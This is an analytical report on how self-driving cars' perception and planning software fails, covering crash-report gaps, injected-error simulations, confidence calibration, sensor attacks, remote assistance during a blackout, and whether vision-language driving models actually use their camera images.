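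Nearly all the prediction cases in the study came from Apple, so they don't show that prediction is the weakest part of self-driving software in general. Apple, which was testing cars at the time, filed 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. It attributed a quarter of its disengagements to prediction in the first year and 60 per cent in the second, which works out at more than 95 per cent of all the prediction cases. Among Waymo's reports, control problems made up more than half in both years, and at Motional, another developer, system problems made up at least 90 per cent.

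The descriptions also give little detail. Only 542 of the 14,778 were distinct, or about 4 per cent, because companies reused the same phrases. In 2023 one newcomer, Bosch, supplied 45 per cent of the distinct descriptions. California provides no standard categories, and each company decides what it has to report. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and leaves out cases where the outcome would have been harmless.

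These reports are therefore good evidence that every stage of the software fails, but they don't reliably measure how often each one does. They also provide little information about crashes, because in nearly all the reported cases a person took over before one could happen.

### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. At first the order covered any physical contact with a driverless car. A version that took effect on 16 June 2025 set a minimum for property damage, close to the thresholds for police reports, which are typically $1,000. Companies must still report any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since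 2014, whatever the amount of damage.

The change makes it easier to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but it also removes useful evidence about perception. A car that nudges a chain at walking pace may do less than $1,000 of damage, yet the same perception error could be much more serious at 40 mph. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 doesn't by itself mean the cars became safer.

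Even counting crashes is hard with the federal database. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies and their contractors often report the same crash several times. They then excluded about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because the car was on private property, a person was driving, or the event did not amount to a crash. The forms do not record who or what was driving at the moment of impact, and they do not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives advice.

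The reports rarely describe the scene model, which is their largest gap for finding causes. Teoh and colleagues had only the companies' written accounts to judge whether the self-driving car was the main contributor to a crash. They answered yes or maybe for 23 of the 159 more serious crashes, including 7 of the 53 rear-end ones. That share is far below the half of all crashes that Cummings attributes to phantom objects, but a company may leave a needless stop out of its account.

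A better form would include the video and predicted paths that NHTSA already requests in some investigations. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report their mileage by month and location.

### Injecting errors on purpose

A simulation can avoid the problem of missing data because researchers know exactly which error they introduced. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information passing from perception to the planner and counted the collisions that followed.

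The simulated car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights. Five cars with the right of way approach along the crossing street and accelerate to 54 km/h. The planner predicts when the intersection will be clear, picks a gap and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. The study covers 18,356 runs, 8,695 of them without an injected error. These baseline runs still included ordinary sensor inaccuracies, and a little over 1 per cent ended in a collision.

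In the other 9,661 runs, the researchers injected one of six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations. The table compares the results with the baseline. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a collision doubled. The last column shows how much closer the car came to the nearest crossing vehicle, on average, than the baseline distance of 8.62 metres.

| Injected error | What the planner received | Odds ratio for a collision | Loss of minimum distance |
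|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car missing | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | All cars missing within a strip 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom detection | A car that did not exist | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Delay | Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |
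| All six together | | 3.09 | 1.60 m |

Missing a real car was the most dangerous error, with collisions in about 6 per cent of runs. The risk also depended on the direction of the error and which car it affected. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but rotating it left had no significant effect, probably because all the traffic came from one side. Hiding the first car in the line, or adding a phantom car in its place, raised the odds about sixfold. The same errors applied to the third car cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline.

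A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference to collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. At 54 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in 0.29 seconds and almost 9 metres in 0.58 seconds. With the longer delay, the self-driving car was therefore wrong about the traffic's position by about the distance it usually kept from it.

The distance figures are less convincing. In half of the test conditions, the program decided at random at the start of each run whether that run would contain an error, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. On average, only about 18 per cent of these runs should have contained one. Yet the average minimum distance across all these runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline. For errors alone to cause that drop, they would have had to shorten the distance by an average of about 9.5 metres in the affected runs, which is more than the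 entire baseline distance of 8.62 metres. If the paper describes the method correctly, these runs and the baseline runs must have differed in some other way.

The collision results do not have this problem. At error probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline. They rose to 2.36 times the baseline at 10 per cent, 3.47 times at 25 per cent and 8.53 times at 50 per cent, as one would expect if the errors were responsible.

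Even so, the ranking applies to one intersection in one simulator with a simple planner, and Nascimento and colleagues say that the size of the effects depends on that setting. The simulation had no pedestrians. It also had no traffic behind the car, so a phantom detection could not cause a rear-end crash, which is its main danger on a real road. On a freeway, phantom detections might be much more or less dangerous relative to missed detections than they were here.

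The odds ratios also measure only how dangerous an error is once somebody has injected it. To find which kind causes the most crashes, one would have to multiply that danger by how often the error occurs in real driving, which the public data don't include.

### How often does the planner rescue the car?

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how often an error leads to a collision. In some runs, a single draw decided whether an error would be present from start to finish. Across all these runs, with or without an error, the odds of a collision were 3.86 times the baseline, so nearly 5 per cent ended in one. If the runs without an error crashed at the baseline rate, roughly a fifth of the runs with an error ended in a collision.

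The other four-fifths include cases where the self-driving car avoided a collision without recovering from the error. Some errors concerned other cars that posed no danger to it, and in some runs it may have stopped and never crossed, which the study does not count as a collision. A brief error is easier to survive because the planner soon gets correct information again. When errors came and went during a run, the odds of avoiding a collision rose by a factor of 2.34.

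A planner's response can also affect how badly people are hurt. *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes* (Galloway, 2023) measured the errors a test car with cameras and lidar made in locating other vehicles on a closed track, then applied those errors to simulated intersection crashes. The errors changed the estimated risk of injury, mainly by changing the direction of the impact. The size of the effect depended on the type of crash and on whether the car only braked or also steered.

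After Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian, its backup system braked too late. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses but then drove on because of a wrong forecast.

No public data show whether these errors more often lead to a crash or are corrected in time on real roads. Crash reports cover only the errors that were not corrected in time. A car that fails to detect a cyclist for half a second and then brakes normally leaves no public record. The companies could estimate the rate from their own logs by comparing what the car perceived at the time with a more careful reconstruction made afterwards.

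### How many miles does it take to show that an error is rare?

Suppose a company says that a software update has made some dangerous error very rare, and its cars then drive *N* miles without a single case. If the true rate is *r* per mile and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below

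*r* = 3/*N*.

Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October 2023 might recur, at the optimistic end, once per 100 million miles. To show that the error happens less often than that, the cars have to drive about 300 million miles without it, or about 474 million miles if it happens once.

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its first 50 million driverless miles. But human drivers would average only 1.1 over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time by chance. The formula puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate at 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

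Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate was below that human rate. It would need about 215 million miles if it had one fatal crash and about 286 million if it had two, even if other drivers caused them. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's cars covered roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so driving 300 million miles would take about a year and a half at that pace. Recalls alone led the company to update its software in June, September and November of 2026. Each update may remove an old error or introduce a new one, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Miles driven on earlier versions are therefore weaker evidence about the current version.

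## Does the system know when it is likely to be wrong?

Crash statistics average over millions of miles, so they can't help a planner decide, in a fraction of a second, how far to trust one detection. If the software could identify which detections were doubtful, the car could slow down for those and drive normally otherwise. Detectors already output a confidence score with each detection, but the score is less informative than it looks.

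### What a confidence score means

A detector attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each object it reports, such as "cyclist, 0.9". Ordinary training does not guarantee that this score means a 90 per cent chance that the object is a cyclist. The network's last layer produces a raw number for each class, and a fixed formula converts these numbers to scores between 0 and 1. Training rewards high scores for correct answers. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, it can improve its result only by pushing those scores closer to 1, even though it will still make mistakes on new images.

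Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts detections into *M* bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, define it as

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

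where |*B*ₘ| is the number of detections in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of detections, acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of the bin that is correct and conf(*B*ₘ) is its average score.

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections, all scored 0.9, and 800 of them are correct. They all fall into one bin, so

ECE = (1,000 / 1,000) × |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1.

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections the same confidence score, and that score is 10 percentage points higher than the share that are correct. If the detector also makes 1,000 detections scored 0.6, of which 600 are correct, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.10 to 0.05, even though it is as overconfident as before on the first group.

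Averaging over all classes can hide a problem in the same way. Mahin and colleagues' night images contain 2,000 labelled cars but only 57 buses, so a detector could be badly overconfident about buses with little effect on its ECE. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) therefore also reports a version of ECE that calculates the error for each class before averaging. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses another version that accounts for how accurately the detector places each object.

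### Missed objects have no score

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives results for three of them. Average precision falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Fall in average precision at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
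| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

DETR's confidence scores were far from its actual accuracy even in daytime. It also detected objects poorly in clear weather, so the way the researchers trained it may partly explain the mismatch.

YOLO11m's result is more worrying, because its calibration error was lower at night than by day even though it found only 36 per cent of the people in the night images, compared with 55 per cent in the daytime ones. Mahin and colleagues treat the low error as a sign that the model's confidence stays reliable in bad conditions. That is fair for the detections it made, but the calibration error leaves out the people it missed, because they have no confidence score.

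A planner has to establish whether the road ahead is empty, but *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied. Software that labels every pixel doesn't solve the problem either. If it gives each of 1,000 pixels a 1 per cent chance of being occupied, multiplying their chances of being empty gives the whole region a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being empty, or about 1 in 23,000. A planner using that figure would almost never treat any stretch of road as clear. The multiplication is wrong because neighbouring pixels tend to be occupied or empty together, but the pixel scores alone don't show how strongly they are linked.

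### Why strange objects can get high scores

A hypothetical classifier separates lorries from cars by length alone. It gives an object *L* metres long a "lorry" score of 1/(1 + *e*^−(*L* − 6)). A vehicle 8 metres long scores 0.88, and one of 12 metres scores 0.998. A fallen tree 20 metres long scores more than 0.99999.

The classifier has learned a boundary between two classes, and an input's confidence score rises with its distance from that boundary, even if the training data contained nothing like it. The same can happen in real networks, which use thousands of features. Many detectors also have a "background" class for everything other than road users. They can assign an unfamiliar object to this class with high confidence, and the scene model then contains nothing where the object is.

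### Rescaling the scores

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before the formula turns them into scores. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images that the network did not train on. With the formula from the lorry example, a score of 0.9 comes from a raw number of about 2.2, and a score of 0.8 from about 1.4. Dividing by 1.6 would therefore lower a score of 0.9 to about 0.8, which fixes the detector that was right 800 times in 1,000.

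But the correction is only right for the mix of images the engineers used. Suppose 500 of those 1,000 detections came from daytime images, with 490 correct, and 500 from night images, with 310 correct. After rescaling, every detection has a score of 0.8 and the ECE is zero. But only 62 per cent of the night detections are correct, so the scores are still much too high for a car that drives mostly at night.

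A correction can also stop working when the size of the region changes. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, temperature scaling cut the calibration error for regions of 1,000 pixels from 0.99 to 0.54, and Platt scaling, a more flexible method, cut it to 0.002. When the researchers applied the corrected scores to regions of other sizes, the error returned to about its original level.

Rescaling also can't restore information that fog has removed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which rescaling improved a detector's calibration on foggy street scenes, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

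### Five models and a stop sign

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and compares their answers. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a wide spread of scores is a useful warning. Agreement is harder to interpret because the networks may all be making the same mistake.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, tested whether an ensemble of five camera-based detectors could recognise a stop sign in time. The ensemble passed if its average score reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, assuming one second to react and then hard braking on a dry road.

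The team ran about 2,000 simulated scenarios that varied the weather, lighting and obstructions, and the ensemble passed many of them. In most of the failures that the study describes in detail, the five detectors disagreed widely. In one, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather. The detectors' average score was close to zero at the stopping distance of 25.6 metres and passed 0.75 only when the car was within 13.6 metres, but their scores varied widely for most of that approach. A planner could have slowed the car in response to that disagreement.

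A test with a real car at 25 mph turned out differently. A person was standing in front of the sign and hid part of it. From 39 metres away until the car reached its stopping distance of a little under 20 metres, all five detectors gave the sign a score near zero, with almost no spread. The average did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. If the car had then taken a full second to react, it would have passed the sign at about 22 mph. (A human was driving, so nobody was in danger.)

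The ensemble's five scores were all near zero, so their spread indicated almost no uncertainty. The ensemble also produces five scores near zero on an ordinary stretch of road with no stop sign, so the planner cannot treat them as a warning.

Some of this agreement came from the method. Vassilev and colleagues set every score below 0.20 to zero, so detectors scoring 0.19 and 0.01 would have appeared to agree completely. The five detectors had also all been trained on the same public collection of photographs and probably shared its gaps. A car that reacted within about 0.4 seconds could still have stopped in time from 13 metres away.

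This was a single run with off-the-shelf detectors. A robotaxi would normally also have the stop sign on its map, but the map would not include a temporary sign or the stop arm of a school bus. Still, one run is enough to show that the detectors in an ensemble can agree and be wrong. The study also found this pattern briefly in simulation, where the average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 and the spread narrowed as the car approached a stop sign with altered colours and texture.

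### Recognising unfamiliar input

Another remedy is a separate check on whether an image resembles the training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild familiar scenes well, so a poor reconstruction suggests the scene is unfamiliar.

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal features of models that answer questions about pictures to measure two kinds of doubt separately. Conflict is high when some features support an answer and others count against it, and ignorance is high when little supports any answer. Failures on unfamiliar pictures were associated with high ignorance. Driving software could use this distinction, because looking again from closer up may resolve a conflict but won't help much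 with an object that the training data never included.

These checks offer only limited protection. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a check flags 95 per cent of those frames along with 1 per cent of familiar ones. Only about one warning in 100 will then be for an unfamiliar frame. Unfamiliar sights are also often harmless, such as a van with an odd paint job. The check would probably have missed the problem at the stop sign, because people standing at the side of a road are very common in training data.

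### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range wide enough to contain the truth a chosen share of the time, rather than correcting the score.

Suppose engineers want a circle around each forecast of a cyclist's position to contain her real position 90 per cent of the time. They run the forecaster on 999 recorded cyclists that it did not train on and rank its errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th error is 2.5 metres, they draw a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres around every future forecast. If the next cyclist comes from the same kind of traffic as the first 999, the error in her forecast is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 900, which would put her inside the circle.

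In general, with *n* recorded cases and an accepted failure rate of *α*, the engineers use the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee is then

P(the true position lies inside the circle) ≥ 1 − *α*.

This holds however bad the forecaster is, because a worse forecaster gets a bigger circle. It also holds for small *n*, as long as the ranking is long enough to include the required position. The only assumption is that the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

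The guarantee holds on average over all cases, but not necessarily in any particular one. If 90 per cent of cyclists ride by day and the circles contain 95 per cent of these, the circles can fail to contain 55 per cent of those who ride at night and still reach 90 per cent overall (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90). The guarantee also covers only cyclists the software has detected, because an undetected cyclist doesn't get a circle.

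Distribution shift breaks the assumption because errors tend to be larger in fog or in a new city, so the next error is more likely to land near the top of the ranking and outside the circle. If 20 per cent of new driving happens in conditions that the recordings did not include, and the circles fail every time in those conditions, the overall success rate drops from 90 to 72 per cent. The real loss would usually be smaller, but the method cannot measure it without labelled examples from the new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* similarly argues that detection thresholds set once, on data like the training data, do not guarantee a particular rate of missed objects in different weather.

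### Two sensors with one cause of failure

These methods are all meant to get more information out of the same data, whereas a second sensor supplies new data. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the two together miss one object in a million.

Now suppose that one object in 10,000 is affected by something that makes both sensors miss it. Out of a million objects, the car misses about 100 because of this shared cause and one because the two sensors miss it independently. That is about 100 times as many misses as you would predict by multiplying the two sensors' miss rates.

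Better sensors barely help in this situation. Making each one ten times as reliable reduces the total from 101 missed objects per million to just over 100. Adding a third sensor also barely helps, unless the shared cause doesn't affect it.

These numbers are invented, but shared causes are easy to find. A person standing in front of a stop sign blocks both the camera and the lidar. Two detectors trained on the same recordings have the same gaps. Sensors also feed into common software, which can discard a correct measurement from any of them. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, argue that extra sensors may not be enough because an early fault spreads through the later stages. They instead predict the output under each possible fault and compare it with the actual output. They demonstrated this method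 on a space robot. It can only diagnose faults that the engineers anticipated.

A company can test whether its sensors fail independently. Among 100,000 objects, the two hypothetical sensors should almost never miss the same one by chance, while the shared cause would produce about ten joint misses. But the labels have to come from a source other than the two sensors, or the test data will leave out the objects that both missed.

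### Altered signs and false sensor returns

Some people cause perception errors on purpose. In laboratory tests, stickers or printed patterns have made detectors miss a traffic sign or detect one that does not exist. The results on commercial cars are much less consistent.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested altered stop signs and speed limit signs on four car models from best-selling brands, all with driver assistance that recognises signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 had no effect, but the other two worked every time, so some cars are vulnerable. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the methods.

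The researchers had designed the alterations on publicly available detectors, and a pattern that fools one detector often fails on another. They also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An alteration that hides a sign from such a system must work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to fool it only once. If the camera gets ten independent looks, an alteration with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each look will hide it throughout the approach only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake with a 10 per cent chance of fooling the camera in each look will succeed at least once 65 per cent of the time. Keeping signs in memory therefore makes fake ones more effective, but the road tests covered only hidden signs.

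Lidar has a comparable weakness. Researchers in California and Japan showed that lasers can make it detect objects that are not there or miss ones that are, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. They tested nine commercial lidar systems and found weaknesses in both early and later generations. Lidar is harder to deceive on a fast, distant car than in a controlled test.

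Combining different kinds of sensor should make a car harder to deceive, but there is little evidence that it does. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on these attacks, found that attacks on systems with several kinds of sensor had targeted only one kind at a time. Few researchers have tested attacks that deceive two kinds at once, which would deliberately give their errors a shared cause. The survey adds that simulators cannot reproduce how attacks perform on real signs or in different weather.

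### What a planner can do with doubt

If the software does register doubt, the planner can slow the car down, stop it or ask remote staff for help.

Slowing down usually has the smallest downside. At 15 mph, the car in the stop-sign test would have needed about 10 metres to stop, so it could have stopped even after detecting the sign at 13 metres. Slowing down does make the journey longer, and braking with traffic behind requires more doubt to justify it. The planner also needs a reason to slow down, and five scores near zero do not provide one. The scene itself might provide one, such as a person standing where they could be hiding a sign.

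Stopping protects people ahead of the car, but a stopped car can block a lane or be hit from behind. Pulling over is not always safer, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while doing so.

Remote staff can resolve uncertainties that the software cannot. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond only when a car sends a request, and do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels more than 5 metres during the longer round trip, not counting the time staff need to look at the video. The delay matters little if the car is already waiting at a junction.

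A car that asks a remote worker a question because it is unsure has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Seven companies told the staff of US Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report contrasts this with a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

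### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

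Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but some cars may have stopped more than once. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that such jams are hard to clear if remote staff handle each car separately.

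The blackout made many cars unsure at the same time. If cars need help at unrelated times, a small team can serve a large fleet. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute and hardly ever wait. If a blackout makes 1,000 of them ask every five minutes, those cars alone send 200 requests a minute, and after ten minutes at least 600 are waiting.

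Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Missy Cummings wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025).

Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests to staff. The change is reasonable if staff nearly always confirmed what the car already planned to do, but it removes a useful check if they sometimes prevented a mistake. Waymo's account of the blackout gives no figure for how often staff prevented mistakes. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry also refused to say how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders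 cannot work out how many staff a fleet would need in the next blackout or in an earthquake.

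## What changes when the driving model reasons in language?

Remote staff can often make sense of a scene that confuses the software because they know about much more than driving. Some developers are trying to give the car similar knowledge by building its software around a vision-language model, a network trained on huge collections of text and images to answer questions about pictures. If the network also outputs a path for the car, engineers call it a vision-language-action model. Such a model can fail in two new ways. It can describe parts of the road scene that aren't in the camera images, and it can give a reason for one manoeuvre and then plan another.

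### From pictures to words to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of these models. Its larger network converts camera images and the car's recent movement into tokens, the small units of data that language models process. It then writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. A smaller network uses the explanation, the images and the recent movement to calculate 64 future positions for the car, a tenth of a second apart. The process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

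The explanation comes before the path, so it can influence the path. But the second network also receives the images and the car's movement, so the path does not have to match the explanation.

Developers use language in different parts of their systems. Waymo's language-trained component interprets unusual scenes, while Wayve's LINGO-2 outputs a commentary as well as a path. In 2025, Li Auto began putting a vision-language-action model into customers' cars in China as driver assistance. NVIDIA has tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets and released a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, for anyone to download. Most of the experiments below used downloadable models like Alpamayo 1.5, which may behave differently from the software companies install in their own cars.

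### Does general knowledge help?

The main argument for these models is that they have some knowledge of things that rarely appear in driving data. Few driving recordings show a burning vehicle in the road, but a language model has learned from many descriptions of fires and how people respond to them.

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1, which explains its driving decisions in words, with a version trained on the same clips to output only a path. On difficult recorded scenes, adding explanations reduced the error over six seconds from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, measured on the best of six predicted paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs instead of 17 per cent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the margin of error was 2 to 3 points, so that difference may be chance. The average distance between at-fault incidents hardly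 changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. Reasoning seems to help, though NVIDIA ran the tests itself and the clearest gain was in staying on the road.

Training a model to drive can also damage the knowledge it started with. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in street scenes, such as whether the car would behave differently if a certain parked vehicle were not there. Cosmos-Reason-2, a model without specialised driving training, scored highest at 70.6 per cent, against 45.8 per cent for random answers. Alpamayo 1.5, which the study treats as a driving version of that model, scored 36.9 per cent. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so part of the drop may reflect poor formatting. But another driving model scored only 2 points below the general model it came from, so the damage seems to depend on how developers train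 the model.

### Answers without a picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a test of whether these models base their answers on the image. It has 20,498 question-answer pairs about perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. The team tested 12 models on clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera), and completely black images.

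The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions, typically about how a particular road user is moving. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
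| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, did as well without images as with them. The questions gave clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the image, and an object at the edge of a side camera's view is more likely to be doing some things than others. The last two models lost most of their accuracy without the images, so they had been using them.

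Open-ended answers were even harder to judge. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. Another language model graded the answers, and advice such as keeping a safe distance gets credit on almost any road. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, many models became less accurate, partly because they now answered that they could not tell. The models could detect the damage to some extent, but rarely mentioned it unprompted.

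The models in DriveBench are now old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models on blank videos, and most were right less than 20 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 9.3 to 1.0 per cent as the blank videos got longer. GPT-5-nano did best, at about 56 per cent.

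*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) is the closest successor to DriveBench. It tests six open models on yes-or-no questions from the driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. The tests are repeated with a blank image, with the questions reworded or negated, and with fog, rain or snow added to the same scene. The models still gave confident driving decisions when the image was blank, and often failed to change their answers when the weather changed.

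Their scores with images also look better than they are. Moondream, the weakest, got 60.1 per cent of the questions right overall, but 76.0 per cent when the correct answer was yes and 46.5 per cent when it was no. These figures imply that the correct answer was no for about 54 per cent of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored only about 6 points less. The best model, LLaVA-OV, scored 78.3 per cent and did almost equally well on both kinds of question.

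### A black frame and a clear road

Suppose a camera fails and sends a black frame, and the model writes that the road ahead is clear. If 90 per cent of the roads in its training data were clear, this is a reasonable guess about a typical road. By Bayes' rule,

P(clear | frame) = P(frame | clear) × P(clear) / P(frame).

A failed camera sends the same black frame whether the road is clear or blocked, so P(frame | clear) equals P(frame), and the two cancel out. The probability that the road is clear therefore stays at 90 per cent, as it was before the frame arrived. Over many failures, a stated confidence of 90 per cent would be well calibrated, but it would contain no information about the road ahead.

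The black frame test cannot show whether the model also guesses when the camera works. Testing that requires pairs of pictures that differ in one important detail, such as the same street with and without a stopped lorry. Three imaginary models show why both tests are necessary.

| Frame | Model that always guesses | Model that uses images but guesses without them | Model that also recognises a failed camera |
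|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Same street with a lorry | Clear | Blocked | Blocked |
| Black frame | Clear | Clear | No usable image |

With 100 such pairs, the tester can score a model by taking the percentage of empty streets it calls clear and subtracting the percentage of blocked streets it calls clear. The first model calls every street clear, so it scores 100 − 100 = 0. If a model calls 98 of the empty streets clear and 5 of the blocked ones, it scores 98 − 5 = 93, which it could not do without using the pictures.

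The tester also has to show the model the same image twice, because some models give varying answers to the same input. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) found one model whose answer changed in 77 per cent of cases when a blank frame replaced the real one. Its answer also changed in 79 per cent when it got the same image again, so the first figure does not show that the model used the image.

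Another of their tests mirrors the picture, so a correct decision to steer left should become one to steer right. The best of six general-purpose models made that switch in only 13 per cent of cases. Some of them still rarely crashed in the simulator, because they nearly always chose to slow down. But two could often tell when the vehicle ahead was too close. Combining their answers for the original and mirrored pictures gave a balanced accuracy of 95 per cent, so a model that is poor at steering could still be useful for warning of hazards.

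### How much does the path depend on the cameras?

A path can also be a guess based on typical driving. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the images from the input to the model Impromptu-VLA, leaving only text about the car's current state and its last three seconds of movement. On recorded drives, the model's average path error rose by just 7 per cent, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. Most cars carry on much as before for the next three seconds, so past movement is usually enough for a low error.

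In simulation, where the car had to deal with hazards, removing the images lowered the model's safety score by 15 per cent. In one run, the model slowed for a stopped car when it had images, but kept driving towards the car without them. Even with images it drove poorly, colliding in 77 per cent of scenarios. Heavily blurring the images lowered the score by 32 per cent, about twice as much as removing them. The images clearly affected the model's driving, though this was barely visible in its error on recorded drives.

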